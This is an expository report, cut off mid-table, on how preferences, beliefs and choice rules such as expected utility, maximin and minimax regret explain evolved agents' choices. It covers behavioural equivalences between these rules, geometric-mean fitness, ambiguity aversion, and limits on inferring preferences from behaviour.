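# Preferences or Choice Principles: Where Behavioural Differences Between Evolved Agents Lie

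## What are preferences, beliefs and choice principles, and why is it hard to tell which one explains a choice?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the outcome of an act depends partly on things outside their control. It treats a choice as the result of what an agent wants, what it believes, and the rule it uses to get from these to an act. Evolutionary game theory studies which kinds of behaviour spread through a population when reproductive success depends on how others behave. Both fields apply to animals, people and any other evolved agents. When two such agents act differently in the same situation, they may want different things, or want the same things but choose by different rules.

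A bird has to choose between two feeding patches. The safe patch always yields 4.5 units of food. The risky patch yields 9 units when it is rich and 1 unit when it is poor, and the bird does not know the odds. Each unit of food adds the same amount to the bird's expected number of offspring. If the bird values food in proportion to its quantity, assumes even odds and chooses the patch with the higher average yield, it will choose the risky patch, where it expects an average of 5 units.

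Two other birds stay with the safe patch. The first also assumes even odds and goes by the average, but each extra unit of food matters less to it than the one before, so it values an amount of food at its square root. It values the safe patch at 2.12 and the risky patch at 2 (the average of 3 and 1). The second bird values food just as the risk-taker does, but it assumes no odds and picks the patch with the better worst yield, which is the safe one (4.5 against 1). An observer who sees only that both birds chose the safe patch can't tell that the first did so because of its preferences and the second because of how it deals with uncertainty.

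### Utility, belief set and choice principle

Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, describe a decision problem using a set S of possible states of the world, a set A of acts, a set Z of outcomes, and a function f that gives the outcome f(s, a) of act a in state s. For the bird, the states are "rich" and "poor", the acts are the two patches, and the outcomes are amounts of food. Deriving a choice from this requires three more facts, all about the agent.

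The first is the agent's utility, a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It is also called the agent's "preferences" or "subjective utility". These numbers need not match how the outcomes affect the agent's reproduction.

The agent also has a belief set B, which contains the probability distributions over states that it considers possible. The belief is precise if B contains one distribution and imprecise, or what economists call "ambiguous", if it contains several. Galeazzi and Rich give the example of a first purchase on the black market. One buyer thinks the chance of getting the goods is exactly 0.7, while another thinks only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The second buyer may have good reason not to be more precise, for instance if two equally experienced friends have reported quite different rates of success. At the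 extreme, the agent rules nothing out, and B contains every possible distribution.

Lastly, a choice principle is a rule that takes a utility and a belief set and returns an act. Economists also call it a decision criterion or decision rule. Galeazzi (2017), in *Play Without Regret*, requires that such a rule apply to any decision an agent might meet. Even a crude rule like "choose the first option that comes to mind" meets this requirement, but "always choose act II" does not, because many decisions have no act II.

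The terminology varies, even between papers by the same authors. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) use "choice principle" for the whole mapping from games to acts, including preferences and beliefs. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2017) use "choice mechanism" for a way of representing a decision together with a method for choosing based on that representation. In this report, "choice principle" means only the rule, and "choice mechanism" means the utility, belief set and rule together.

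### Three choice principles

A choice between two acts is easy under almost any rule if one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every state and better in some. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance. Choosing among acts that nothing dominates is harder. Neither of the two patches dominates the other, since the risky one is better when it is rich and worse when it is poor.

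**Expected utility maximisation** weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. For a precise belief p, the agent chooses a to maximise

Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s, a)).

This has been the dominant account of rational choice in economics, largely because of a theorem by Leonard Savage (1954). As Galeazzi recounts it, Savage stated seven axioms about an agent's preferences among its options and proved that an agent satisfies them if and only if it can be represented as maximising expected utility for some utility and some probabilistic belief. Maximising expected utility requires a single probability distribution. An agent with no information about the odds can get one by treating all states as equally likely (the principle of insufficient reason), which is how the risk-taking bird gets its even odds.

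**Maximin** picks the act whose worst case is best. In its simplest form the agent chooses a to maximise

min over s of u(f(s, a)).

Maximin ignores probabilities and the exact size of the utilities, so any bird that prefers more food to less will stay in the safe patch, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Maximin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, extends the idea to belief sets. The agent works out the expected utility of each act under every distribution in B and picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. A bird that thinks the chance of a rich patch lies between 0.3 and 0.7 values the risky patch at 3.4, its expected yield when the chance is 0.3, and still chooses the safe patch. If B contains only one distribution, each act has only one expected utility, and the rule becomes expected utility maximisation. This bird's caution therefore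 comes from its rule and its imprecise belief together, since it would choose the risky patch if it believed the odds were exactly even.

Abraham Wald studied rules of this family in 1950 because, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he was concerned about how anyone could specify the probabilities. Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" a year later. His complaint has some force, because a decision maker who uses maximin to choose a medical treatment after a randomised trial ignores the trial data, whatever they show.

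**Minimax regret** also looks for the act that holds up best across states, but it measures each act against what the agent could have had. The regret of act a in state s is the shortfall from the best available act in that state,

R(a, s) = [max over a′ of u(f(s, a′))] − u(f(s, a)),

and the agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. For a bird that values food linearly, the figures are these.

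| Patch | Food if rich | Food if poor | Regret if rich | Regret if poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Risky | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The largest regret is 4.5 in the safe patch and 3.5 in the risky one, so the bird chooses the risky patch. The maximin bird has the same utility and also doesn't know the odds, but it chooses the safe patch. People sometimes confuse the two rules, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes, though they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

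An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Adding an option that the agent will not take can raise the best achievable result in some state, and so change which of the other options the agent chooses. The statistician Herman Chernoff thought that no reasonable criterion should allow this. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that this objection is too weak a reason to reject minimax regret, because when the rule selects a single act, no other available act dominates it.

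Galeazzi and Rich study two ways to extend the rule to beliefs that are imprecise but exclude some distributions. Realization-regret averages an act's regrets in the table under each distribution in B. Distribution-regret is the gap between the act's expected utility and the highest expected utility of any act under the same distribution. In both cases, the agent chooses the act whose largest regret over B is smallest. The two methods can lead to different choices even when there are only two patches. Suppose the bird puts the chance of a rich patch between 0.1 and 0.75. The largest realization-regret is 3.375 for the safe patch and 3.15 for the risky one, so the bird chooses the risky patch if it minimises realization-regret. If it minimises distribution-regret, it chooses the safe patch, where the largest value is 2.5 compared with 2.7 for the risky one. A full description of a regret minimiser's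 rule therefore has to specify which kind of regret it minimises.

### Fitness and selection

Fitness is an agent's expected reproductive success, the quantity on which natural selection acts. Utility may track fitness or differ from it. The square-root bird's utility differs because the bird values the ninth unit of food less than the first, even though both add equally to its fitness.

The payoffs in a fitness game are amounts of fitness. Models of preference evolution also give each player a subjective utility. In the standard version, as Galeazzi and Franke describe it, each player chooses the act that is best by its own subjective utility and then receives the fitness that the game assigns. Suppose that two players who both cooperate get a fitness of 2 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player whose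 utility is its own fitness defects, because defecting gives it more fitness whatever the other does. An altruist, whose utility is the sum of both fitnesses, cooperates whatever the other does (4 against 3 if the partner cooperates, 3 against 2 if it defects). When the two meet, the altruist gets a utility of 3 but a fitness of 0, and only fitness determines how many descendants it has.

Whether a type can last depends on how it fares against newcomers. Let F(t, r) be the fitness of type t when it meets type r. Type t is evolutionarily stable if, for every other type r, F(t, t) is at least as high as F(r, t) and, if they are equal, F(t, r) is higher than F(r, r). When mutants are rare, both types mostly meet t, so the first comparison usually determines which is fitter, and the rarer meetings with mutants break ties. Neutral stability keeps the first condition but, after a tie, requires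 only that F(t, r) be at least as high as F(r, r), so a mutant may do as well as t but no better.

The replicator dynamics, due to Taylor and Jonker (1978), describe how the shares of the types change over time. In the form that Galeazzi (2022), in *Games with Different Decision Criteria*, gives, the share pᵢ of type i changes at the rate

pᵢ × (fitness of type i − average fitness in the population).

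Types with above-average fitness become more common, and those with below-average fitness become rarer. Adding a small chance that offspring differ in type from their parents gives the replicator-mutator dynamics, in which a lost type can reappear.

In a simplified version of the bird example, no bird's yield depends on the others. The risky patch is rich three days in ten, so it yields 3.4 on average, and the population is split equally among risk-takers and two cautious types, square-root birds and maximin birds. Average fitness is 4.13. The risk-takers' share shrinks at a rate of about 0.24, and each cautious type's share grows at about 0.12. Because the cautious types always have the same fitness, the ratio between them never changes. A population of only square-root birds is neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable, since a risk-taking mutant would do worse and a maximin mutant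 would do equally well. If the patch were rich every other day, the risk-takers would average 5 and displace both cautious types.

In a single game, a choice principle is indistinguishable from a fixed act, so one recurring decision is a poor setting for comparing general rules. In 2013, the behavioural ecologist Tim Fawcett and colleagues gave the name "behavioral gambit" to the habit of modelling the evolution of behaviour while neglecting the mechanism that produces it. They argued that no animal can inherit a separate response for every situation, so selection should produce psychological mechanisms that do well on average across many. Galeazzi responds to this criticism with the multigame environment, in which a population plays many different games, each with some probability, and a type's fitness is its average over all of them.

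### Why the act does not reveal its cause

An observer usually sees only the act and has to infer the preferences, beliefs and choice principle behind it, and a change in one of these can offset a change in another. Belief alone can explain why a bird chooses the safe patch. A bird that values food linearly and maximises expected utility will play safe if it puts the chance of a rich patch at 0.4, because the risky patch is then worth 4.2, less than the safe patch. It will switch to the risky patch once that chance rises above 0.4375. For the square-root bird the threshold is about 0.56, so it can think a rich patch slightly more likely than not and still play safe. A maximin bird with linear utility chooses the safe patch as long as the lowest chance in its belief set is under 0.4375, however high the highest is.

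If theorists can adjust the unknowns without limit, they can make almost any behaviour look like expected utility maximisation. Galeazzi discusses this worry under the name "redescriptionism". For example, when people cooperate in an experimental Prisoner's Dilemma, a theorist can add a concern for fairness to their utility and call them rational maximisers. That explanation may be right, but it is so easy to construct that we have reason to want evidence for it beyond the cooperation it is meant to explain.

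Galeazzi points out that an observer who knows how a player formed its beliefs can rule out some combinations of belief and principle, and may be able to infer the principle. Observing more varied choices also helps. *Learning Decision Criteria from Play* (Galeazzi and Madsen, 2024) works out which games lead players to reveal their decision criteria through their acts. The two cautious birds, for example, would choose differently from each other once they learned that the odds were even.

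Even this cannot distinguish some pairs of mechanisms, because a feature of the rule can be moved into the utility without changing any choice. Regret is the standard example. In Galeazzi and Franke's 2015 paper, every agent follows maximin expected utility, and regret is a kind of preference, with some agents valuing outcomes by how far they fall short of the best reply. In Galeazzi's thesis, the agents value fitness itself, and regret is part of the choice principle. The behaviour is the same in both. Galeazzi knows of no conclusive argument for either description and says that his decision was "more a matter of intuition than a necessary choice".

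## Which different mechanisms produce the same choices?

Two mechanisms are behaviourally equivalent over a class of situations if they select the same acts, including any ties, in every situation in that class. The class has to be part of the claim because two mechanisms can make the same choices between any two options but different choices among three.

### Expected regret and expected utility

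Consider an agent with a precise belief p. Let M(s) be the highest utility available in state s, so that the regret of act a in that state is M(s) − u(f(s, a)). Its expected regret is

Σₛ p(s) · M(s) − Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s, a)).

The first sum does not depend on the act a, so it is the same for every act on the menu. The second sum is the act's expected utility, so the act with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected regret. The bird's best available yields are 9 and 4.5, which average 6.75 at even odds. The safe patch has an expected regret of 2.25 (6.75 minus 4.5) and the risky patch 1.75 (6.75 minus 5), so the bird chooses the risky patch under either rule.

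This holds for any number of acts and states and any precise belief, as long as the belief doesn't depend on the act chosen. It also holds for distribution-regret, which subtracts an act's expected utility from the highest expected utility on the menu, because that maximum is also a constant. More generally, adding to an agent's utilities an amount that depends only on the state doesn't change what an expected utility maximiser chooses.

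Galeazzi and Franke state the equivalence in their 2015 paper but still treat agents that value fitness and agents that value low regret as separate types, because their descendants may differ. All the agents in that model follow maximin expected utility. If a mutation replaces the belief in even odds with a belief set that rules nothing out, the fitness-valuing bird's descendant maximises its worst-case expected fitness and moves to the safe patch, while the regret-valuing bird's descendant minimises its largest regret and stays in the risky one.

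### Minimax regret with two acts and two states

In a symmetric two-by-two game, each player chooses act I or act II and receives the following payoffs.

| Own act | Other plays I | Other plays II |
|---|---|---|
| I | a | b |
| II | c | d |

The other player's act is the unknown state. A player who treats the two states as equally likely and maximises expected utility chooses I when (a + b)/2 > (c + d)/2, or equivalently a + b > c + d.

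If one act dominates the other, a player who rules out no distribution and minimises its largest regret chooses the dominant act, because that act has zero regret in both states. The dominant act also has the larger payoff sum, so the even-odds player makes the same choice.

If neither act dominates, each is better in one state. Suppose that I is better against I (a > c) and II is better against II (d > b). A player who chooses I regrets it only when the other plays II, by d − b, and a player who chooses II regrets it only when the other plays I, by a − c. The regret minimiser therefore chooses I when d − b < a − c, which rearranges to a + b > c + d, the even-odds player's condition for choosing I. The argument is the same with the states swapped, and when a + b = c + d both kinds of player are indifferent.

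The proof uses only the player's own payoffs, so it covers any choice between two acts with two possible states, whether or not the game is symmetric. The regret-minimising bird and the risk-taking bird will therefore make the same choice between any two patches with two possible states, whatever the yields.

Galeazzi and Franke simulated random symmetric two-by-two games and found slightly different average payoffs for the two types, such as 6.629 and 6.633 against regret minimisers. From these gaps they inferred that each type could invade a population of the other. The gaps probably come from how the simulation broke ties, because the two rules can lead to different acts only when a + b = c + d. Such ties were common because the payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to 10.

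The result also extends to partial uncertainty. Suppose the agent thinks that the chance of the first state lies between l and h. Let D(q) be the expected advantage of act I over act II when that chance is q. The largest distribution-regret of act I is the furthest that D falls below zero between l and h, and that of act II is the furthest that D rises above zero. Since D is a straight line, both extremes are at the ends of the interval. The agent therefore chooses I when D(l) + D(h) > 0. This is equivalent to D being positive at the midpoint, so the agent chooses like an expected utility maximiser who believes that the chance of the first state is (l + h)/2.

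An agent that minimises realization-regret chooses the same act as an expected utility maximiser with a different belief, one that puts the chance of the first state at h/(1 + h − l). If I is better in the first state, the largest realization-regret is (1 − l)(d − b) for I and h(a − c) for II. If II is better in the first state, it is h(c − a) for I and (1 − l)(b − d) for II. Comparing the two regrets gives the same formula in both cases.

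For the bird that puts the chance of a rich patch between 0.1 and 0.75, the midpoint is 0.425 and the other formula gives about 0.455. The risky patch becomes the better bet at 0.4375, which lies between them, so the bird chooses different patches under the two regret rules. Neither the midpoint nor the other value depends on the payoffs, so each equivalence holds for every two-act, two-state choice with the same belief set.

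With three states, minimax regret and even odds can lead to different choices. Suppose act X yields 3, 0 and 0, and act Y yields 0, 2 and 2. The largest regret is 2 for X and 3 for Y, so the regret minimiser chooses X. The averages are 1 for X and 1.33 for Y, so the even-odds agent chooses Y. The choices differ because the average reflects both of X's regrets of 2, while minimax regret considers only the largest regret for each act. Adding a third act can also make the choices differ.

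### Regret as a preference

The regret transformation replaces the payoff of each act in each state with minus its regret. The bird's values change as follows.

| Patch | Value if rich | Value if poor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Risky | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

An act's worst transformed value is the negative of its largest regret, so the act with the best worst case is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Maximin on the transformed values therefore always selects the same acts as minimax regret on the original values, for any number of acts and states. The result also holds for belief sets, where maximin expected utility on the transformed values selects the same acts as minimising realization-regret.

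Distribution-regret doesn't fit this scheme. Its benchmark is the highest expected utility under a given distribution, and the act that achieves it can change with the distribution. To treat distribution-regret as a preference in the same way, a theorist would need a utility that depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on acts and states.

Even ordinary regret requires a broad notion of preference. The safe patch yields 4.5 units of food in both states, but its transformed value is −4.5 in one and 0 in the other. The bird must therefore be valuing something like "4.5 units when 9 were available", rather than just 4.5 units of food. Galeazzi and Franke allow for this by defining a preference type as a function from a whole game to a set of subjective utilities. For their altruistic type and their competitive type, which subtracts the partner's fitness from its own, utility depends only on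 the two payoffs from the acts actually played. For the regret type, it also depends on what its other acts would have earned.

Theorists can put regret in an agent's preferences if they let utility depend on comparisons as well as on what the agent receives. Otherwise, they will put it in the choice principle.

Agents can also reach the same choices by applying the same steps in a different order. One agent might discard dominated acts and then use minimax regret to choose among the rest, while another minimises regret first and then discards any dominated acts that remain. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) proves that both end up with the same set of acts. Discarding dominated acts leaves every other act's regret unchanged, because in each state some undominated act does at least as well as the ones removed. An act also never has a larger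 regret than an act it dominates, so at least one undominated act always has the smallest regret on the menu.

### Geometric mean and logarithmic utility

Reproduction multiplies a lineage from one generation to the next, so the average number of offspring can be a poor guide to its growth. Suppose an animal with a safe strategy leaves 2.2 offspring every year, while one with a risky strategy leaves 4 in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely and independent, and each generation lasts a year. The risky strategy has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but its geometric mean is 2 (the square root of 4 × 1), which is lower than the safe strategy's 2.2.

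Over ten good and ten bad years, a founder that takes the risk has about 1.05 million descendants (4¹⁰), and one that plays safe has about 7.05 million (2.2²⁰). The risky strategy still has a much higher expected number of descendants, about 91 million (2.5²⁰), because a few unusually lucky runs of years produce enormous numbers.

If r(s) is the number of offspring in state s, the geometric mean G is the product of all the r(s), each raised to the power p(s). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

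ln G = Σₛ p(s) · ln r(s).

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm of offspring. The option with the highest geometric mean also has the highest expected logarithm, because the logarithm always rises with its argument. Here the expected logarithm is 0.69 for the risky strategy and 0.79 for the safe one. This equivalence holds for any set of options with positive offspring numbers. An option that sometimes leaves no offspring has a geometric mean of zero and ranks last on both measures.

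An animal that plays safe could therefore value offspring linearly and rank its options by the geometric mean, or value them logarithmically and maximise expected utility. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares these two possibilities to an old dispute in economics. Maurice Allais argued in 1952 that an agent may dislike variation in utility itself, apart from the diminishing value of money. Orthodox theorists replied that a utility function only represents the agent's preferences among gambles, which already include its attitude to risk. Okasha argues that in biology the two causes are distinct. Selection can favour caution because each extra unit of food brings fewer extra offspring, or because variable offspring numbers slow a lineage's growth even when offspring rise in proportion to food.

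Variation has this second effect only if the whole population shares the risk, as it does with a harsh winter. If each animal's risk is independent, as it may be with predators, about half of a large risk-taking population leave 4 offspring each year and the other half leave 1. The population then grows by a factor of 2.5 every year and outgrows the safe one. An individual faces the same lottery in both cases, a half chance of 4 offspring and a half chance of 1, but selection favours logarithmic utility when the risk is shared and linear utility when it is independent.

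Arthur Robson studied mixtures of the two kinds of risk in 1996. In the model that Okasha attributes to Robson and John McNamara, r(s) is the average number of offspring in state s after individual luck has evened out, and selection favours the type with the highest expected ln r(s). Robson compared two lotteries. In lottery A, either everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal chances. In lottery B, each individual has its own even chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. Anyone who prefers more offspring and considers only their own chances will choose A, which has the same worst result and a better best one, so no utility function that increases with an individual's own offspring can lead an expected utility maximiser to choose B. But a population that chooses B grows by a factor of 4.75 every year, while one that chooses A grows by a geometric mean factor of 3, so selection favours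 B.

Okasha describes a way to restore expected utility maximisation, due to Philip Curry and Alan Grafen. Let r̄(s) be the population's average number of offspring in state s. The criterion is then

Σₛ p(s) · r(s) / r̄(s).

The same formula can describe unusual preferences or distorted beliefs, depending on whether r̄(s) divides the offspring numbers or the probabilities. In the first case, the agent has correct beliefs and cares about how many offspring it has relative to others. In the second, it cares about its absolute number of offspring but gives too much weight to states in which everyone does badly.

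This criterion agrees with long-run growth only when r̄(s) is the average in a population that already has the best strategy, which may be a mixture. If a small share ε of such a population switches to another act, expected log growth changes by approximately ε times (the act's score on the criterion − 1). No switch can increase growth at the optimum, so no act scores above 1. In the example with 2.2 offspring, growth is fastest when 11 animals in 36 take the risk. That population averages 2.75 offspring in good years and 1.83 in bad ones, and both acts score exactly 1. In a population where everyone plays safe, the risky act scores 1.14, so an agent that cares about relative offspring would take the risk, even though a lineage that always took it would grow more slowly than those playing safe.

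Okasha doubts that evolution could often produce such preferences, because an animal would have to track how well the rest of the population was reproducing. He thinks it plausible that animals care about their absolute number of offspring, or about food and sex, and depart from expected utility maximisation as a result. This argument is about what brains can do and doesn't establish which departures to expect.

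### Ambiguity aversion and Wald's theorem

Expected utility maximisation can explain the maximin bird's choice of the safe patch if the bird believes the chance of a rich patch is below 0.4375. If we add a third patch that yields 9 when the first risky patch is poor and 1 when it is rich, the maximin bird still chooses the safe patch, but no belief can now explain that choice as expected utility maximisation. The bird would have to believe the chance is below 0.4375 for the safe patch to beat the first risky patch, and above 0.5625 for it to beat the new one. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments of 1961 revealed a similar pattern in people, who often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones.

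But the bird could toss a coin to choose between the two risky patches. It would then expect 5 units in either state, which is more than the safe patch provides. More generally, with finitely many acts and states, an act maximises expected utility for some belief if and only if no randomised act has a higher expected utility in every state.

If a randomised act is better than another act in every state, it is better on average under any belief, so the other act is never optimal. For the converse, each act can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in each state. The points for all randomised acts form a convex set, because a mixture of two randomised acts is itself a randomised act. Let v be the point for an act that no randomised act beats in every state. The region of points that exceed v in every coordinate is also convex and does not overlap the first set,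 so a flat surface can separate the two. The region above v extends without limit in every positive direction, so the weights that define the surface can't be negative, and dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities. Under those probabilities, no act has a higher expected utility than the act at v.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) takes this version of the result from a 1984 lemma by David Pearce. The result goes back to the complete class theorem in statistics, which Wald proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) for procedures that minimise expected loss under some prior distribution. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (2017), Kuzmics applied the theorem to ambiguity aversion and concluded that an agent who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict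 with expected utility theory and still always choose as if it maximised expected utility.

An ambiguity-averse agent's choice looks like expected utility maximisation, with the same utility function, exactly when no randomised act beats it in every state. The standard models of ambiguity aversion already rule out acts that a single other act beats in every state. So the only choices they can explain and expected utility can't are acts that some mixture, but no single act, beats in every state. An agent will never choose one of these if it can randomise, keeps to the result, and values a mixture by its expected utility in each state. The maximin bird will use a coin to choose if it has one, and so might an expected utility maximiser who believes that the odds are even.

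The theorem supplies a belief for each choice, but the beliefs may conflict. Suppose the maximin bird compares the safe patch with each of the two risky patches separately. It chooses the safe patch both times, and no single belief fits both choices. If the same unknown state governs both choices and the bird plans them together, two safe choices yield 9 units in total and two risky ones yield 10 in either state, so the maximin bird will take both risks. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, emphasise this difference between treating decisions in isolation and integrating them into one problem. It matters in experiments that pay subjects for one randomly selected decision, since the random selection could work like the bird's coin. According to the paper, arguments that random selection hides ambiguity aversion assume that subjects integrate their decisions and that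 the uncertainty is resolved before the selection.

Ambiguity-averse agents can sometimes hedge without tossing a coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics study a trader who can place limit orders, which specify in advance how much to buy or sell at each price. Suppose an asset will be worth 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader thinks the chance of 1 is between a quarter and three quarters. A trader who sees the price first and follows maximin expected utility will not trade at prices between −0.5 and 0.5. If prices are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and carry no information about the asset's value, a limit order that reproduces this behaviour earns 0.375 on average. An order to buy one unit below 0 and sell one above it earns 0.5. These averages are the same whatever the asset is worth, so the second order is better in both states. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, under mild conditions, every limit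 order that expected utility can't explain is worse in every state than some other single order. Ambiguity-averse traders who commit to limit orders are therefore indistinguishable from expected utility maximisers with the same attitude to risk.

All of this assumes that agents avoid dominated options, and many people seem not to. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) offered 27 subjects a $10 prize for a correct bet. They could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Before betting, they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn, and they had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible sequence. The most common plan (13 subjects) was to bet on white after one green and one yellow ball, in either order. Betting on whichever colour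 came first would have been better. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so this bet wins half the time after a mixed draw, compared with 49% for white.

In all, 18 of the 27 chose plans that another plan dominates, which neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion allow. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 83%. But *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox (2023)* reports a similar result from a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% of whom preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous one that always had a better chance of winning. Neither expected utility nor maximin expected utility correctly describes such people.

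### Any behaviour fits many pairs of preferences and rules

The equivalences so far are between particular mechanisms. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about an agent without knowing anything about its mechanism in advance. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An agent's policy π specifies its action in every state of its environment. A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. A planner is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes everything in the mechanism except the preferences. They assume the observer knows the environment and the entire policy.

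Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, knowing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

A natural reply is that this planner is contrived and that an observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They consider three contrived pairs:

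- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1

The three contrived pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the policy π. A short program can apply that planner to that reward function to get π, and another short program can build any of the three pairs from π. Each contrived pair is therefore at most a small constant c more complex than the simplest pair, and so at most c more complex than the true one.

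A similar argument applies to an agent that wants the opposite of what the true agent wants. Its reward function is the true one with the sign reversed, and its planner reverses the sign again before doing what the true planner does. The policy is the same, and the complexity changes by at most c. Simplicity alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that pursues its goals from one that has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them.

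The proofs assume a programming language in which these constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude as unreasonable any language designed to give the true pair a one-character description and all other pairs very long ones. They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They reason that a full account of human irrationality would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

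Requiring a choice principle to apply to any decision would exclude the first contrived planner, which always outputs the same policy, but not the second, because "take the action with the highest immediate reward" can be applied to any decision. The second planner's contrivance is in its reward function, so to exclude it, preferences must be restricted, for example to outcomes rather than the acts themselves.

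With stronger assumptions, an observer can identify part of the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann write that if the agent is known to act optimally, observing it in sufficiently varied environments determines its reward function except for the choice of zero and unit, which doesn't affect its preferences. A weaker assumption is that the agent makes random errors but chooses better actions more often. This leads to wrong inferences when people err systematically. A 2019 proposal they cite starts from a planner that makes such random errors and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour.

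Armstrong and Mindermann argue against using evolution to supply the missing assumption. Apparent biases may have been the best use of limited thinking power in ancestral environments, so an observer could work out the planner from what selection favoured. They argue that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

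## What observations could tell the two apart?

An observer can often tell preferences and choice principles apart if they can assume that the agent's utility stays the same from one choice to the next. An experiment shows less the more freely the observer may adjust the utility, because they can then explain each new choice by giving the agent a new one.

### A fixed utility against maximin

The square-root bird and the maximin bird both preferred a certain 4.5 units of food to a patch that yields 9 or 1. Suppose the poor yield rises from 1 to 4 and the birds still don't know the odds. The square-root bird assumes even odds, so it values the risky patch at 2.5 (the average of 3 and 2) and the safe patch at 2.12, and it switches to the risky patch. The maximin bird stays with the safe patch, because the risky patch's worst yield, 4, is still less than 4.5.

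This choice separates maximin from the square-root utility but not from every cautious utility. Consider a bird that assumes even odds and maximises expected utility, but values x units of food at −exp(−kx). The larger k is, the faster the value of extra food falls off. This bird plays safe if

exp(−4.5k) < ½ [exp(−9k) + exp(−4k)],

which is true once k exceeds about 1.4. A bird with k = 2 has therefore made the same two choices as the maximin bird. If the poor yield rises again, to 4.49, the bird with k = 2 gambles and the maximin bird still doesn't. To keep playing safe, the exponential bird would need a k above about 69.

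These thresholds follow from a general bound. Let m be a patch's worst yield and q the probability of that yield. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount of food that the bird values as highly as the patch. It can't be lower than m. Because every outcome has negative utility, the patch's expected utility is at most −q · exp(−km), the contribution of the worst outcome alone, so the certainty equivalent is at most

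m + ln(1/q) / k.

As k grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the bird ranks patches by their worst yields. In this sense, maximin is the limit of increasing risk aversion. Any k above ln(1/q)/δ reproduces a finite list of maximin choices if the worst yields in each choice differ by at least δ. Here q is now the smallest probability of a worst yield. When q is 1/2, the threshold for k is 1.39 if δ is 0.5 and 69 if δ is 0.01.

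But once the observer commits to a utility, a further choice can refute it. If the utility rises with food, the experimenter can raise the poor yield of the risky patch towards the safe yield. The possible loss of utility then shrinks towards zero while the possible gain stays the same, so a bird maximising that utility eventually gambles. The exception is a utility that jumps at the safe yield, since a bird that starves on less than 4.5 units has good reason to refuse a gamble on 9 or 4.49. But an increasing function can have only countably many jumps, so the experimenter can repeat the test with a safe yield where there is no jump. For any fixed utility, some choice will distinguish it from maximin, but no finite series of such choices will rule out a utility that the observer refits after each one.

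The experiment also needs to control for the bird's beliefs. A bird with linear utility that maximises expected utility would refuse a gamble on 9 or 4.49 if it thought the chance of 9 was below about 0.2%. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by separately offering a second patch that is rich when the first is poor, as with the two risky patches in the discussion of ambiguity aversion. The maximin bird refuses both patches, but no single belief would lead a bird with linear utility that maximises expected utility to do so.

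Another approach is to measure the utility when the odds are known and then hold it fixed when they are unknown. Once it knows that the odds are even, a bird that follows maximin expected utility and values food linearly will take the original gamble on 9 or 1, while an exponential bird with a k of 70 will refuse it.

### Changing the menu

Minimax regret agrees with expected utility maximisation at even odds when an agent has only two options and there are two states. Adding or removing a third option can tell the two rules apart.

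*Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) gives an example in which Ida plays a game against Joe. Ida thinks the chance that Joe plays r is between 0.25 and 1, and she minimises her largest realization-regret.

| Ida's act | Payoff if Joe plays l | Payoff if Joe plays r | Largest regret, all four acts | Largest regret without u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0 | 3 | – |
| m | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
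| c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

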